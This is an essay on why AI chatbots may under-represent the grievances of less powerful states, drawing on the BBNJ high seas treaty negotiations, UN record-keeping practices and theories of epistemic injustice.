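# Why language models under-represent the grievances of less powerful states

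## The argument, and the background it needs

Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Diplomats and officials use them to look up treaties, draft statements and prepare for negotiations. The models' answers may favour the views of powerful states over the complaints of weaker ones. Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*. They connected a chatbot to documents from the negotiation of the 2023 UN treaty on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, known as the BBNJ Agreement or High Seas Treaty. They asked it whether the treaty had prioritised access and benefit-sharing. Benefit-sharing is the duty to share money, data or technology gained from a resource, in this case the genetic material of marine life. The chatbot answered "Yes" and cited the committee,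 guidelines and reports that the treaty provides for. It again answered yes when asked for the perspective of developing countries. Ziegler and colleagues say that most negotiators from those countries would disagree, because they think the final text does not do enough.

The answer did not indicate that states had fought over these provisions for years. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the omission to the celebratory tone of UN documents and to an etiquette that keeps many developing countries from putting their complaints in writing. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a few exchanges with a 2023 chatbot and a judgment about negotiators' opinions that is not based on a survey. But the concern applies to more than one treaty, because diplomats write documents for other states to agree on. A model that learns from such documents, or looks up answers in them, may repeat their tone and miss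 the grievances of less powerful states. A less powerful state here is one with little money, staff or leverage in a negotiation. Most are developing countries, but the two groups are not identical. China, for example, negotiates alongside the developing countries but does not lack leverage. A grievance is a state's complaint that a rule, bargain or procedure treated it unfairly.

### How states negotiate a treaty at the UN

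A UN treaty often starts with a mandate from the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote. The Assembly set up a working group on the high seas in 2004. In 2011 that group recommended a "package" of four subjects, which the Assembly later told negotiators to address "together and as a whole" (United Nations, 2023). In a package, a state can accept less on one subject in return for more on another. The finished treaty contains the agreed terms but doesn't record what each side gave up to get them.

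A preparatory committee met four times in 2016 and 2017, and a conference of governments opened in September 2018. It had a mandate for four sessions but needed a fifth, which broke off without agreement in August 2022 and resumed in February 2023. The conference president, Rena Lee of Singapore, first circulated a paper of options, then in 2019 a "zero draft" in treaty language. Delegates put brackets around wording they do not yet accept, and much of their work is removing the brackets, so the rival versions disappear from the draft as agreement nears.

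Few states do this alone. The Group of 77 and China speaks for developing countries as a whole. Smaller blocs, such as the African Group, the Alliance of Small Island States and the Pacific Small Island Developing States, speak for narrower interests, and the European Union negotiates for its members. Blocs also work together. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 February 2023* (2023) mentions a benefit-sharing proposal that built on a joint submission by African, Caribbean, Latin American and Pacific island groups. A bloc gives a small delegation shared staff and more bargaining weight, but its statements are already compromises, and one member's complaint may be dropped before the bloc speaks.

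Much of the bargaining takes place in informal consultations, which have no official record. The last substantive session on the high seas ended with about 36 hours of them behind closed doors, and by the final morning delegates were drafting in what Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) called "informal-informal-informals". The Bulletin is an independent reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, and it is often the fullest public account of a session. But its *Summary report, 20 February* (2023) names few speakers because of the informal setting, and it covers only part of the talks on genetic resources because delegates held most of them in private. Small delegations had to follow every part of the text, while large ones had separate negotiators for different parts. The public first saw the agreed text almost 24 hours after the session closed.

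On 19 June 2023 the conference adopted the treaty by consensus, meaning that no state formally objected and no vote was held. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023), Russia distanced itself from the consensus but did not demand a vote, out of respect for the many developing countries that expected the treaty to promote their rights. Diplomats call such a statement, in which a state records its reservations about a text it has let pass or voted on, an explanation of position. Venezuela made one as well. The wording of dissent can also be negotiated. Lee suspended the next day's plenary for over two hours while delegates settled how the conference report would mention Russia's statement, which they did in a footnote (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023).

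### The BBNJ Agreement and the dispute over genetic resources

The Agreement covers the high seas and the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction, nearly two-thirds of the ocean. The United Nations lists four main issues, which match the package of 2011:

- marine genetic resources, including the fair and equitable sharing of benefits;
- area-based management tools, such as marine protected areas;
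- environmental impact assessments;
- capacity-building and the transfer of marine technology.

Genetic resources caused the most trouble. Deep-sea organisms carry genetic material that companies may turn into medicines and other products, but most developing countries lack the ships, laboratories and specialists needed to collect and sequence it. Developing countries wanted the treaty to apply the principle of the common heritage of humankind, under which a resource belongs to everyone and its benefits should be shared. Developed states with research fleets mostly preferred the freedom of the high seas, under which whoever can collect the material may use it. Some states also had interests that did not fit this division. Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a "multi-dimensional" chessboard on which states active in the high seas, states with territorial disputes and states outside the UN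 Convention on the Law of the Sea (the parent treaty of 1982) each protected their own interests.

Both principles ended up in the list that guides the parties. Developing countries also won payments. Developed parties must pay half their assessed contribution to the treaty's budget into a special fund each year, until the parties decide how to share the proceeds of commercial use. Benefit-sharing also covers "digital sequence information", genetic data stored on computers. Szostek, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Science challenges and solutions to support implementation* that the Agreement does not define the term.

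They got less on other points. The treaty has no provision on intellectual property, which some delegations had sought as a way to trace the use of genetic material and protect benefit-sharing. The parties have yet to choose among milestone payments, a percentage of sales and periodic fees. The Agreement's general objective refers only to conservation and sustainable use, although one bloc had warned during the talks that it could not accept a treaty whose objective left out benefit-sharing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the bloc.

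The documents support the chatbot's "yes" more than the comment by Ziegler and colleagues suggests. In the United Nations' *Compilation of statements made by delegations under item 5* (2023), the Group of 77 and China calls the adopted text "first and foremost a victory of developing countries" and praises its "truly balanced model of benefit sharing". The same statement mentions the "immense pressures" on developing countries during the talks. A bloc's leader speaking at a celebration has reason to claim a win, but the claim may also be sincere, since the draft of August 2022 had offered developing countries much less. Negotiators can regard a text as a victory over the previous draft and still think it falls short. The chatbot's answer left out developing countries' dissatisfaction with the text.

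The dispute is still open in late 2026. The Agreement entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties by IISD's count (*BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026), and passed 100 in September (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). The first Conference of the Parties, the treaty's decision-making body, will meet in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. It will set up the secretariat, adopt working rules and make decisions on how the funds will operate.

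Only parties can take part in those decisions. The Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026) lists 104 parties in late October, 22 of them African. To attend as a party, a state must deposit its ratification by 12 December. If no more African states do so, 32 will watch without a vote. South Africa, which signed in June 2025, will probably be among them (Walters, 2026, *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*). If consensus fails, rules on sharing monetary benefits need a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the votes can block a proposal. African parties hold about 21%, too few to block one alone. Even a favourable rule may bring in little money. A voluntary fund for genetic data under another treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, has received $6,000 from two companies since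 February 2025, according to the Institute for Security Studies.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, from a training corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each point in the corpus, the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers of leading models rarely publish their corpora, so outsiders cannot count how much of the text about a given treaty comes from governments and how much from their critics.

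Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how a model answers, including its tone and caution. Developers train the model on example conversations and reward the kinds of answers they want. A model that learned the language of both press releases and protests in pretraining can learn in post-training to use one style more than the other, or to avoid taking sides.

In retrieval, a program searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Ziegler and colleagues used retrieval because their model's corpus ended in September 2021, before the treaty text existed. The passages, the question and any instructions together make up the prompt, and changing its wording can change the answer. An omission may therefore come from the corpus, post-training, the retrieved passages or the wording of the prompt, and the answer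 alone rarely shows which.

### Five steps

Ziegler and colleagues discuss several sources of bias side by side. The strand that concerns diplomatic documents can stand as a general argument about official records, meaning text that governments and international bodies issue or file, such as treaties, resolutions, reports, meeting records and submitted statements. It runs as follows:

1. Official records understate objections.
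2. The understatement falls harder on less powerful states.
3. On many diplomatic questions, most of the text a model can reach is official or derived from official text.
4. Models reproduce the emphasis of their text.
5. Post-training, retrieval and prompting do not restore what was lost.

Each step of the argument can fail separately, with different consequences. If official records report objections fairly well, models have little bias to inherit from them, and a one-sided answer has some other cause. The high seas negotiation offers some support for this possibility. The UN published well over a hundred pages of delegations' statements after the adoption. In March 2023, Nicaragua complained in open session that the process lacked equality, equity and transparency and made it hard for smaller developing countries to take part, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported the complaint and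 attributed it to Nicaragua. Since records do include some objections, the argument has to be that they include too few, or that they give them too little prominence relative to the praise.

It is also possible that records soften every state's objections equally. A model would then give bland answers about all states, which would be a defect but not a bias against weaker states. Russia's footnote could support either view. A powerful state's dissent was reduced to a footnote, but Russia also had the standing to hold up a plenary for two hours until it was satisfied with the footnote.

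The claim about the supply of text is probably the one whose truth depends most on the subject. Journalists, scholars and campaigners write at length about some disputes, such as African ministers' protest against closed-door bargaining at the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle. The ministers refused to join the consensus, the talks collapsed, and the Institute for Security Studies still cites the episode as a warning. A model's training data contains plenty of unofficial text about Seattle, but it may contain very little about a technical committee that met for a week and issued a four-page report.

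Whether a model copies emphasis depends on the model. An experienced diplomat knows that "a rich discussion" can mean a quarrel, and a model trained on enough diplomatic texts and commentary might learn to interpret such phrases the same way. Ziegler and colleagues found that theirs did not, but they used mainly GPT-3.5, a model from 2022 and 2023, with some further trials on GPT-4.

Finally, later stages might repair the loss. If a better set of documents or a more specific question brings the objections back, the under-representation is real but can be corrected, and responsibility shifts to whoever builds the tool or asks the question. However, no search can recover an undocumented perspective, which is a view that people held and perhaps voiced but never wrote down in a source others can consult.

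Even if one of the five steps failed, models might still treat less powerful states unfairly. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the large quantity of online text developed countries produce on every subject also leads to one-sided answers, regardless of diplomatic manners. An experiment that finds a one-sided answer therefore supports the five-step argument only if it can distinguish between the two causes.

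## What it means for a grievance to be missing

To measure whether chatbots leave out weaker states' grievances, researchers must first decide what counts as a grievance and how much attention it should get.

### Grievances, positions and interests

In the high seas talks, a developing country with no research ships had an interest in sharing the income from marine genetic resources. Its position was what its delegates asked for, such as a percentage of sales. It had a grievance only if it believed that other states had treated it unfairly, for example by settling the terms in more parallel meetings than its two delegates could attend. A state can get most of what it wanted and still resent the process, as the Group of 77 and China's statement on the treaty suggests.

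A chatbot that answers "developing countries wanted payments for genetic data" has reported a position. To report the grievance, it would also have to say that those countries thought the outcome or the procedure unfair, and why. The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot makes a similar point about strikes in *Silencing the Past* (1995). He argues that a competent description of a strike has to include the workers' own reasons. Stating that they were absent, or even that they agreed to stay at home, is not enough, since they might have agreed to do so because of heavy snow. A delegation's abstention is just as ambiguous, because it may be a protest or may mean that the capital sent no instructions.

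The complaints that reach the UN come from governments, and a government may speak mainly for itself. It might call a fishing quota unfair to its people when the main loser is a company close to its ministers. Even in a democracy, the link between state and people is uncertain. In *We the People*, Collins and Lawford-Smith ask whether a whole population signs a treaty when its state does. They find arguments on both sides, and their answer varies between democracies, depending partly on how much discretion officeholders have. Fishing communities or Indigenous peoples may also have complaints against their own government that it has no reason to raise abroad. Those complaints matter, but they are not the state's grievances, so a model could report every government's protest in full and still leave them out.

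A model can report a grievance without endorsing it. The sentence "the government considers the quota unfair" is true if the government holds that view, whether or not the quota is fair. A good answer attributes the complaint, gives the reasons for it and mentions any evidence against it.

### Choosing a baseline

A grievance can be under-represented only relative to some standard for how much representation it should have. That standard could be equal weight for every state, weight by population, each state's share of the written record, or what a well-informed participant in the negotiation would report.

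The same text can look more lopsided under one baseline than under another. In 2006 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, produced a report on how the separate regimes of international law fit together. Gathii (2020), in *The Promise of International Law*, found that the report mentions Africa fewer than 10 times, mostly in connection with decisions of the International Court of Justice, and Europe more than 170 times. Mentions are not grievances, but they are easy to count. Africa had more states and more people than Europe, so the report looks very lopsided whether states are weighted equally or by population. It looks less lopsided when compared with the written record. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights began work only in 2006, when the European Court of Human Rights had over four decades of judgments behind it, so a report that followed the supply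 of case law would have mentioned Europe far more often. A specialist might still have objected to the imbalance. Gathii cites Rachel Murray, who wrote, also in 2006, that international lawyers neglected African human rights institutions because they thought them of less value.

Weighting states equally and weighting them by population lead to the same conclusion about Africa, but not about small islands. The dozen or so Pacific small island states make up roughly 6% of the UN's members but well under 1% of the world's people. An answer that gave them 3% of its space would under-represent them if states are weighted equally and over-represent them if they are weighted by population.

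Ziegler and colleagues use two baselines without distinguishing them. The first underlies their worry about the volume of online text from developed countries, although a model that reflects this imbalance is exactly proportionate to the written record. The second, which underlies their objection to the chatbot's "yes", is what negotiators from developing countries would have answered.

The participant baseline fits the question best. Equal weight and population are rules for allocating seats or votes, and they would require as many complaints from a contented state as from an aggrieved one of the same size. The written record cannot reveal grievances that were lost before anyone wrote them down, but it can help identify bias that the model adds. If a model reproduces a smaller share of one state's documented complaints than of another's, it is adding bias beyond what is in the record.

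An answer under-represents a grievance if it omits or plays down the grievance when well-informed participants, asked the same question, would have reported it. The question matters because a user who asks how many ratifications a treaty requires does not need a history of the quarrel. The choice of participants also matters, because an aggrieved delegation may exaggerate its complaint and the other side may prefer to forget it. A fair test would therefore consult both, which takes a lot of work, and its results will depend on people's memories and candour.

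### Four kinds of absence

A grievance can be lost at several points between a delegate's mind and a chatbot's answer. Trouillot, who studied how Western historians neglected the Haitian Revolution, identified four moments at which silences enter history: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the retrospective judgment of what was significant. A grievance reaches a language model through similar but not identical stages.

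| Kind of absence | Example | Closest moment in Trouillot |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | A delegate complains in a corridor and nobody makes a note | Making of sources |
| Written but not public | An embassy sends a confidential cable to its capital | Making of archives |
| Public but not collected | A ministry prints a speech that nobody scans or translates | Making of archives |
| Collected but not voiced | The corpus contains a protest that the model leaves out | Making of narratives |

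The making of archives corresponds to two kinds of absence, because a secret cable and an unscanned speech need different remedies. Retrospective significance has no row in the table because it comes after the chatbot's answer, when officials copy its account into briefings and others begin to treat it as settled.

A document can be in one collection and missing from another. Gathii says that the international law made in Arusha, the Tanzanian city that hosts two international courts, is "hiding in plain sight". Scholars know the courts' decisions, but casebooks take most of their examples from places such as Geneva, New York and Washington. Similarly, a judgment may be in a general training corpus but not among the documents that a legal research tool searches.

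Ziegler and colleagues conflate several kinds of absence. Within a few paragraphs, they describe developing countries' criticisms as poorly documented, not translated into English, not publicly documented and veiled by polite language. A translator could add an untranslated criticism to the collection, but not one that nobody wrote down. Veiled criticism is a borderline case, but it seems reasonable to count it as written if an informed reader would recognise it. By that standard, a model that repeats the polite phrase without explaining it has failed to express a complaint that is in its collection.

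Trouillot's examples show why the distinction matters. He wrote about a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, just by rearranging evidence already in his sources. The neglect of the Revolution as a whole was harder to undo. He argues that contemporaries found a successful slave revolution unthinkable, so they already treated it as insignificant in their records, and he had no new facts with which to correct them. A better question might get a language model to mention a figure like the colonel, but it would help much less where the people who wrote the sources had dismissed the whole subject.

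### A chain of probabilities

The four stages can be written as a chain:

P(voiced) = P(written) × P(public, if written) × P(collected, if public) × P(voiced, if collected)

Each factor is the share of grievances that survive one stage, out of those that survived the stage before. The following figures are invented to show how the chain works.

| Stage | Less powerful state | Powerful state |
|---|---|---|
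| Written | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Public, if written | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Collected, if public | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Voiced, if collected | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All four stages | 0.084 | 0.389 |

Out of 1,000 grievances on each side, the model's output includes 84 of the less powerful state's and 389 of the powerful state's. The powerful state's grievances are therefore 4.6 times as likely to reach the user. Its advantage is at most 1.6 to 1 at any single stage, but these advantages multiply across the stages.

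Now suppose a perfect model reproduces every grievance in its collection. The less powerful state's figure rises from 0.084 to 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so 79% of its grievances are still missing. The powerful state's figure rises to about 0.65. The ratio between them falls from 4.6 to 3.1, but the difference grows from 30 percentage points to 44. Whether the perfect model is fairer depends on whether one cares about the ratio or the difference. Perfecting the model does help the weaker state more than perfecting any other single stage would, because the model's factor, 0.4, is the lowest of that state's four.

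Each factor in the multiplication is conditional on the stage before it, so the stages need not be independent. But all the factors must describe the same set of grievances. Multiplying a publication rate from trade talks by a chatbot's score on a marine treaty would give a meaningless result. The first factor is the hardest to estimate, because counting complaints that nobody wrote down means asking the people who had them.

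A model can also generate a complaint that is not in its collection by inferring it from similar disputes. The chain leaves out such guesses. Some will be right, but the user has no document to check them against.

Trouillot would probably object to the chain. He warns against studying a narrative through "a mere chronology of its silences", because his moments overlap and power enters at different times and from different angles. The arithmetic still holds, but a reformer cannot assume that improving one factor will leave the others unchanged. For example, if a conference decides to publish its working papers, delegates may put fewer complaints into them. Suppose the chance that a less powerful state's written complaint is published rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the chance that the state writes the complaint down falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The share of its grievances that are written down and published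 then falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

### Undocumented perspectives

Undocumented perspectives include every grievance that nobody wrote down, and those in confidential files for as long as the files stay closed. In the invented example, they account for 70% of the less powerful state's grievances and 28% of the powerful state's. An undocumented perspective can be documented later. Woods and Deere Birkbeck, in *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, analysed what representatives of small states thought about the constraints they faced in trade negotiations. Such research records views after the event, as the speakers remember them and are willing to state them.

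In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, the political scientist James Scott offers one explanation for why such views go unrecorded. He distinguishes the public transcript, which is the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate them, from the hidden transcript, which is what subordinates say among themselves when the powerful are not watching. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), a review of the book, explains that someone who sees only the public deference will conclude that subordinates accept their situation, when they may only be performing.

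Scott's argument implies that a record full of thanks and congratulations would look much the same whether the weaker states were content or not, so it cannot prove either contentment or a hidden complaint. According to a reader's comment on the review, Timothy Mitchell objected that Scott, in an earlier book, had read too much resistance into peasants' everyday acts and overlooked their resignation to exploitation they believed inevitable. A delegation may likewise have given up expecting anything better, and so may have no worked-out objection to recover. The hidden transcript also does not by itself show that weaker states lose more, because Scott holds that the powerful, too, have private discussions they cannot openly acknowledge.

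The idea of a hidden transcript applies fairly well to states. It concerns how people behave in front of different audiences, and diplomats have plenty of places to talk offstage, such as a bloc's coordination meeting or a hotel bar. The main difference is that gossip among peasants usually leaves no trace, while foreign ministries keep files, so part of a state's hidden transcript is in cables that historians may one day read.

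The philosopher Kristie Dotson describes something narrower, which she calls testimonial smothering, in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011). Speakers limit their testimony to what their audience has shown it can understand. *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (Warman, 2021) explains that Dotson thinks this typically happens when hearers could easily misunderstand the testimony in a way that would do harm, and have shown the speaker that they are not competent to receive it. In these cases, their incompetence comes, or appears to come, from "pernicious ignorance", a lack of knowledge that follows from their social position. In Dotson's example, African American women keep silent about domestic violence because hearers may take their accounts as proof of a racist stereotype.

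Dotson adds a cause that lies with the audience, which makes the test demanding enough that much diplomatic silence would fail it. If a delegate says nothing because a donor would understand the complaint and cut aid, no one has misunderstood anything. Warman's version comes closer to this case because it covers hearers' attitudes as well as their false beliefs, and Warman suggests including their behaviour. Warman also considers people outside the conversation. In one study that Warman cites, a third of the women interviewed said that fear of repercussions from their abusers had kept them from telling a health practitioner. The stakes for a delegate are very different, but a delegate may also worry more about who will read the minutes than about the people in the room.

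Dotson calls it testimonial smothering when speakers hold back testimony because their audience seems unwilling or unable to understand it. Individual delegates can do this, but it is less clear that a state can. A state's delegates may be silent because officials in the capital weighed the likely consequences of speaking and told them not to, perhaps after agreeing to drop the complaint in exchange for a concession. To show smothering rather than tactics, a researcher would need evidence that other delegations had already misunderstood similar complaints.

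Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes wrongs done to people as knowers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Epistemic Injustice*, testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts people at an unfair disadvantage in understanding their own experience. Before feminists coined the term "sexual harassment", women who suffered it struggled to explain what was wrong with it, even to themselves. A state could be in a comparable position. Before the word "biopiracy" came into use, a country could object to a particular company's use of its plants but had no common name for the pattern. The chain of probabilities leaves out such losses because it starts with grievances that people have already formed.

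In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga apply Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice to language models. They argue that when a model merges competing readings of marine treaties into a single answer, the result is a form of this injustice, because small island states and Indigenous peoples may then never see a reading that would serve them. This stretches Fricker's concept. In her cases the idea is missing from society's shared concepts, whereas here lawyers already have the alternative reading and the model leaves it out.

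The experiment behind the argument also supports the simpler description. Researchers gave four models a database of 377 provisions from three treaties and asked them to find those relevant to 15 legal questions. The best model found 53% of the relevant provisions. The rest had been collected in the database, but the model didn't report them. The concept would fit better if officials came to rely on chatbots so heavily that the omitted readings fell out of use.

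Fricker's theory is the hardest of the three to apply to states. The wrong she describes affects a person in a capacity "essential to human value", and a state is not a human being. Wendt, in *The state as person in international theory*, defends speaking of states as persons with interests and identities. A reply, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), casts doubt on whether any real state is the perfect corporate agent this requires. Medina (2022), in *Group agential epistemic injustice*, offers a middle course by extending Fricker's concept to marginalised groups. His account covers cases where others let a group take part but neutralise its contributions by the way they receive them. A chatbot can do something similar by writing that "some countries raised concerns" and saying no more, which the chain would count as a grievance voiced.

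If leaving out a state's grievance wrongs anyone, it is more likely to wrong the delegates who made the complaint, or the people whose experience it described, than the state itself. If a government's complaint served only its ministers, leaving it out may wrong nobody, but the model's answer is still incomplete.

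## How official diplomatic records leave out disagreement

Some kinds of official record from UN meetings preserve far more disagreement than others. A treaty's final text seldom shows who opposed it, but a verbatim record of the meeting that adopted it may contain an angry speech in full. The first step of the argument is that official records understate objections, and whether that is true depends on the kind of record.

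### What each kind of record keeps

The table lists six kinds of official record and one independent one, roughly from the least dissent to the most.

| Record | Who writes it | What happens to an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The negotiating states | It disappears, apart from an occasional footnote |
| Chair's summary | The chair, usually with UN staff | It often appears without a name, as the view of "some delegations" |
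| Summary record | UN précis-writers | It appears in shortened form under the speaker's name |
| Verbatim record | UN reporters | It appears in full |
| Explanation of position | The objecting state | It appears in the state's own words, if the state chose to speak |
| Submitted proposal | A state or bloc | The original demand appears as it stood before bargaining |
| Earth Negotiations Bulletin | Independent reporters | It appears in shortened form, with names mainly for open meetings |

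The records would rank differently if judged by how many meetings each covers. A verbatim record contains every word of a formal session, but the Bulletin also reports on talks for which the UN keeps no record. In *Direct Observation* (2023), which advises researchers on how to observe international organisations, De Pryck and Rauch call the Bulletin's reports "relatively neutral" and recommend them as a supplement to fieldwork.

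Chairs write summaries on their own authority, so no state has to approve the wording, and no general rule requires a chair to name the states that objected. Reports that a whole committee approves can also leave out the names. In 2017, the preparatory committee for the high seas treaty divided its recommendations into points on which most delegations agreed and points on which they differed. It listed the common heritage of humankind and the freedom of the high seas among the points of difference, without naming the states on either side.

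Rule 58 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* provides verbatim records for the Assembly's full meetings and for its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Assembly decides what form of record its other main committees receive, and no Assembly body may have both verbatim and summary records. The choice can affect how fully dissent is recorded. The *UNBIS Guidelines for Specific Types of UN Documents and Publications*, a UN manual for library cataloguers, describes a verbatim record as a full first-person account and a summary record as a condensed third-person one.

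According to UN Geneva's *What are summary records?*, précis-writers listen to the meeting, check names and references, and finish the condensed record within a week. A state then has a week to request corrections, which staff compare with the sound recording, so a delegation can't quietly soften what it said. But précis-writers must choose what to shorten. UN Geneva advises speakers to submit prepared texts beforehand and to say so if they want a particular point on the record. A complaint that a delegate makes in passing is less likely to appear there.

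Explanations of position give a state more control over the wording, but in the General Assembly each is limited to ten minutes, and a state may not explain its vote on its own proposal. A government that has sponsored a compromise therefore cannot use an explanation of vote to record what it disliked, although it can still make a general statement. Submitted proposals are fuller and more technical. They show a state's position but do not always mention a grievance. Delegates also circulate "non-papers", which have no official status and often never enter an archive.

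Even a recorded objection can be hard to find. The UN often releases meeting records in their original languages first, and the cataloguers' manual warned in 2008 of "sometimes long delays" before English versions appeared. In one example from the manual, cataloguers had filed a record of 53 separate Assembly actions under six main subjects. A reader searching by subject would have had trouble finding one state's remark about one of those actions.

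### Meetings without a record

A UN body gets summary records only if a resolution or other official document has already entitled it to them. Most working groups, drafting groups and informal consultations are not entitled to them. The UN climate convention has neither verbatim nor summary records, even of its main conference. The official report of each session gives the decisions but little of the debate.

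The Security Council keeps verbatim records of its public meetings, but not of the consultations where it does much of its bargaining. Global Policy Forum's *Informal Consultations* collects criticism of this practice from the late 1990s. The critics were not only from developing countries, as the collection includes a 1997 statement by Portugal's ambassador, António Monteiro. Some closed meetings are recorded, but outsiders cannot read the record. The General Assembly's General Committee, which helps set the agenda, met in private on 6 September 2023. The library entry for the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting (closed)* (2023) lists six pages under restricted distribution.

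Sound recordings cover somewhat more. Under Rule 58, the UN must record meetings of the Assembly and its main committees, but it records smaller bodies and special conferences only if they ask. None of these recordings capture informal conversations outside the meetings. De Pryck and Rauch quote the anthropologist Birgit Müller, who wrote that researchers studying international organisations found their "most precious materials" mostly in chance encounters and by watching, rather than in official transcripts. This is good evidence that transcripts miss a lot of what happens, though what they miss may not all be grievances, since anthropologists are interested in many other things.

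### Budget cuts in 2025 and 2026

The UN now has less money to produce and translate records. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) puts the regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, about 7% below the year before, and reports that the UN cut some 2,900 posts on 1 January. In July the UN's controller said that regular-budget cash would run out by the end of August unless more states paid, according to *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (Xinhua, 2026). *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General has since proposed a 2027 budget that is another 1.2% lower.

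In the opinion article *Artificial Intelligence at UN* (2026), Abdellaoui writes that the UN's language services leave posts empty when people retire and expect more output from the remaining staff. The article quotes the UN's spokesman, who acknowledged "about a 20% staff cut" last year and said that technology had eliminated some posts. He was asked about UN personnel in general, so the figure for translators may be higher or lower.

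None of these accounts reports a cut in the number of meeting records. The cuts documented in ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) instead affect the reports that independent human rights experts make to the Assembly. Slower translation is only a reasonable guess, based on the empty posts. Pressure to shorten records long predates the present crisis. A 1988 United Nations document lists a 1969 appeal by the Assembly for records "less voluminous and less costly".

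Cheap machine transcription may make the official record more complete. The UN now posts machine transcripts of some meetings, and *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) links to one for the Argentine president's speech in September. If the UN transcribed its existing sound recordings in the same way, it could make public many statements that now exist only as audio, though meetings that nobody recorded would still be missing.

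### How dissent disappears from a text

A vote produces a list of which states were for, against or abstaining, but adoption by consensus does not. A state that was delighted with a text therefore looks the same in the record as one that gave up opposing it, unless one of them asks to speak. States still have good reasons to prefer consensus. It makes the outcome more likely to be carried out, and it can help weaker states, because a small delegation can threaten to block a text when a majority can't simply outvote it.

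Bracketed wording disappears gradually as delegates settle each phrase, and the brackets rarely show who objected. Earlier drafts usually remain available as conference documents, so a reader can compare them to see what changed. The reasons are harder to recover because delegates mostly gave them in informal meetings.

Negotiators also end disputes by choosing words that each side can read its own way. In the high seas treaty, they did this with the dispute over whether the common heritage principle covers marine genetic resources. Article 7 refers to the principle as one "which is set out in the Convention", meaning the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. That Convention applies the principle to the deep seabed and its resources, which it defines as minerals. A developed state can therefore argue that the principle doesn't cover genetic material. A developing state can answer that the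 principle would not be in a treaty about living things unless it applied to them. Both sides accepted the wording without having to record their disagreement about its meaning.

Polite wording can also hide disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues say that delegates who disagree will write that they had "very rich discussions" or "robust exchanges". This is plausible, but they don't count how often such phrases conceal a disagreement, or how often delegates state one openly.

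For the wider point about etiquette, they cite the geographer Fiona McConnell's *Performing Diplomatic Decorum* (2018), which studies how people behave in order to be taken seriously as diplomats. McConnell interprets diplomatic behaviour using concepts from Aristotle's theory of rhetoric and from the theatre, asking which styles of speech and conduct suit which setting, and what happens when someone breaks the unwritten rules. The people in the study represent minorities, indigenous peoples and stateless nations. Appropriate behaviour matters more than usual for them because they are outsiders who want to be accepted.

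McConnell has also worked with such representatives directly, helping to run a workshop in Brussels where 27 participants practised delivering their message and lobbying the UN and the European Union (UNPO, *Combining EU and UN Advocacy and Performing as a Diplomat*, 2016). For a later study, *Digital geographies of diplomacy* (2024), Manby and McConnell watched three sessions of the UN Human Rights Council online and interviewed 23 participants. They found that video links connected some people who would otherwise not have met, but made some existing exclusions worse. McConnell's notes from one session describe several almost inaudible statements and an interpreter struggling to keep up with a fast speaker.

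This research supports the claim by Ziegler and colleagues only indirectly. A delegate from Malawi or Fiji may feel less pressure to be polite than a representative of a stateless people, because the delegate, unlike the representative, has a seat that nobody can take away for rudeness. McConnell also describes people who deliberately break the rules of decorum to emphasize that they are different, so etiquette does not always silence a complaint. Neither study measures how much spoken criticism the official record leaves out.

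### Compensation in the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change leaves out a dispute over compensation that appears in an earlier negotiating text. Small island states wanted help with "loss and damage", the negotiators' term for harm from climate change that measures such as sea walls cannot prevent. In February 2015, delegates in Geneva compiled a long negotiating text with many alternatives. One included a facility for people displaced by climate change, with compensation among its tasks. Another left loss and damage out of the agreement. The text did not name the states behind either alternative.

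Article 8 of the final Agreement covers loss and damage, although some states had wanted no mention of it. Those states won a more important point in a separate decision that the conference adopted along with the Agreement. Paragraph 51 of that decision provides that Article 8 gives no basis for "any liability or compensation", an exclusion the United States had pressed hard for. The proposed facility had become a task force that would make recommendations about displacement.

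Several Pacific states, among them the Cook Islands, Nauru and Tuvalu, put their objection in separate declarations when they signed or ratified, so it appears in neither document. They stated that by joining they were not giving up any rights under international law concerning states' responsibility for the effects of climate change. Nauru cited paragraph 51 and reserved the right to keep raising liability and compensation. Anyone can read the declarations in the UN's online treaty collection, below the list of parties, but someone who reads only the Agreement will see neither the exclusion nor the objection to it.

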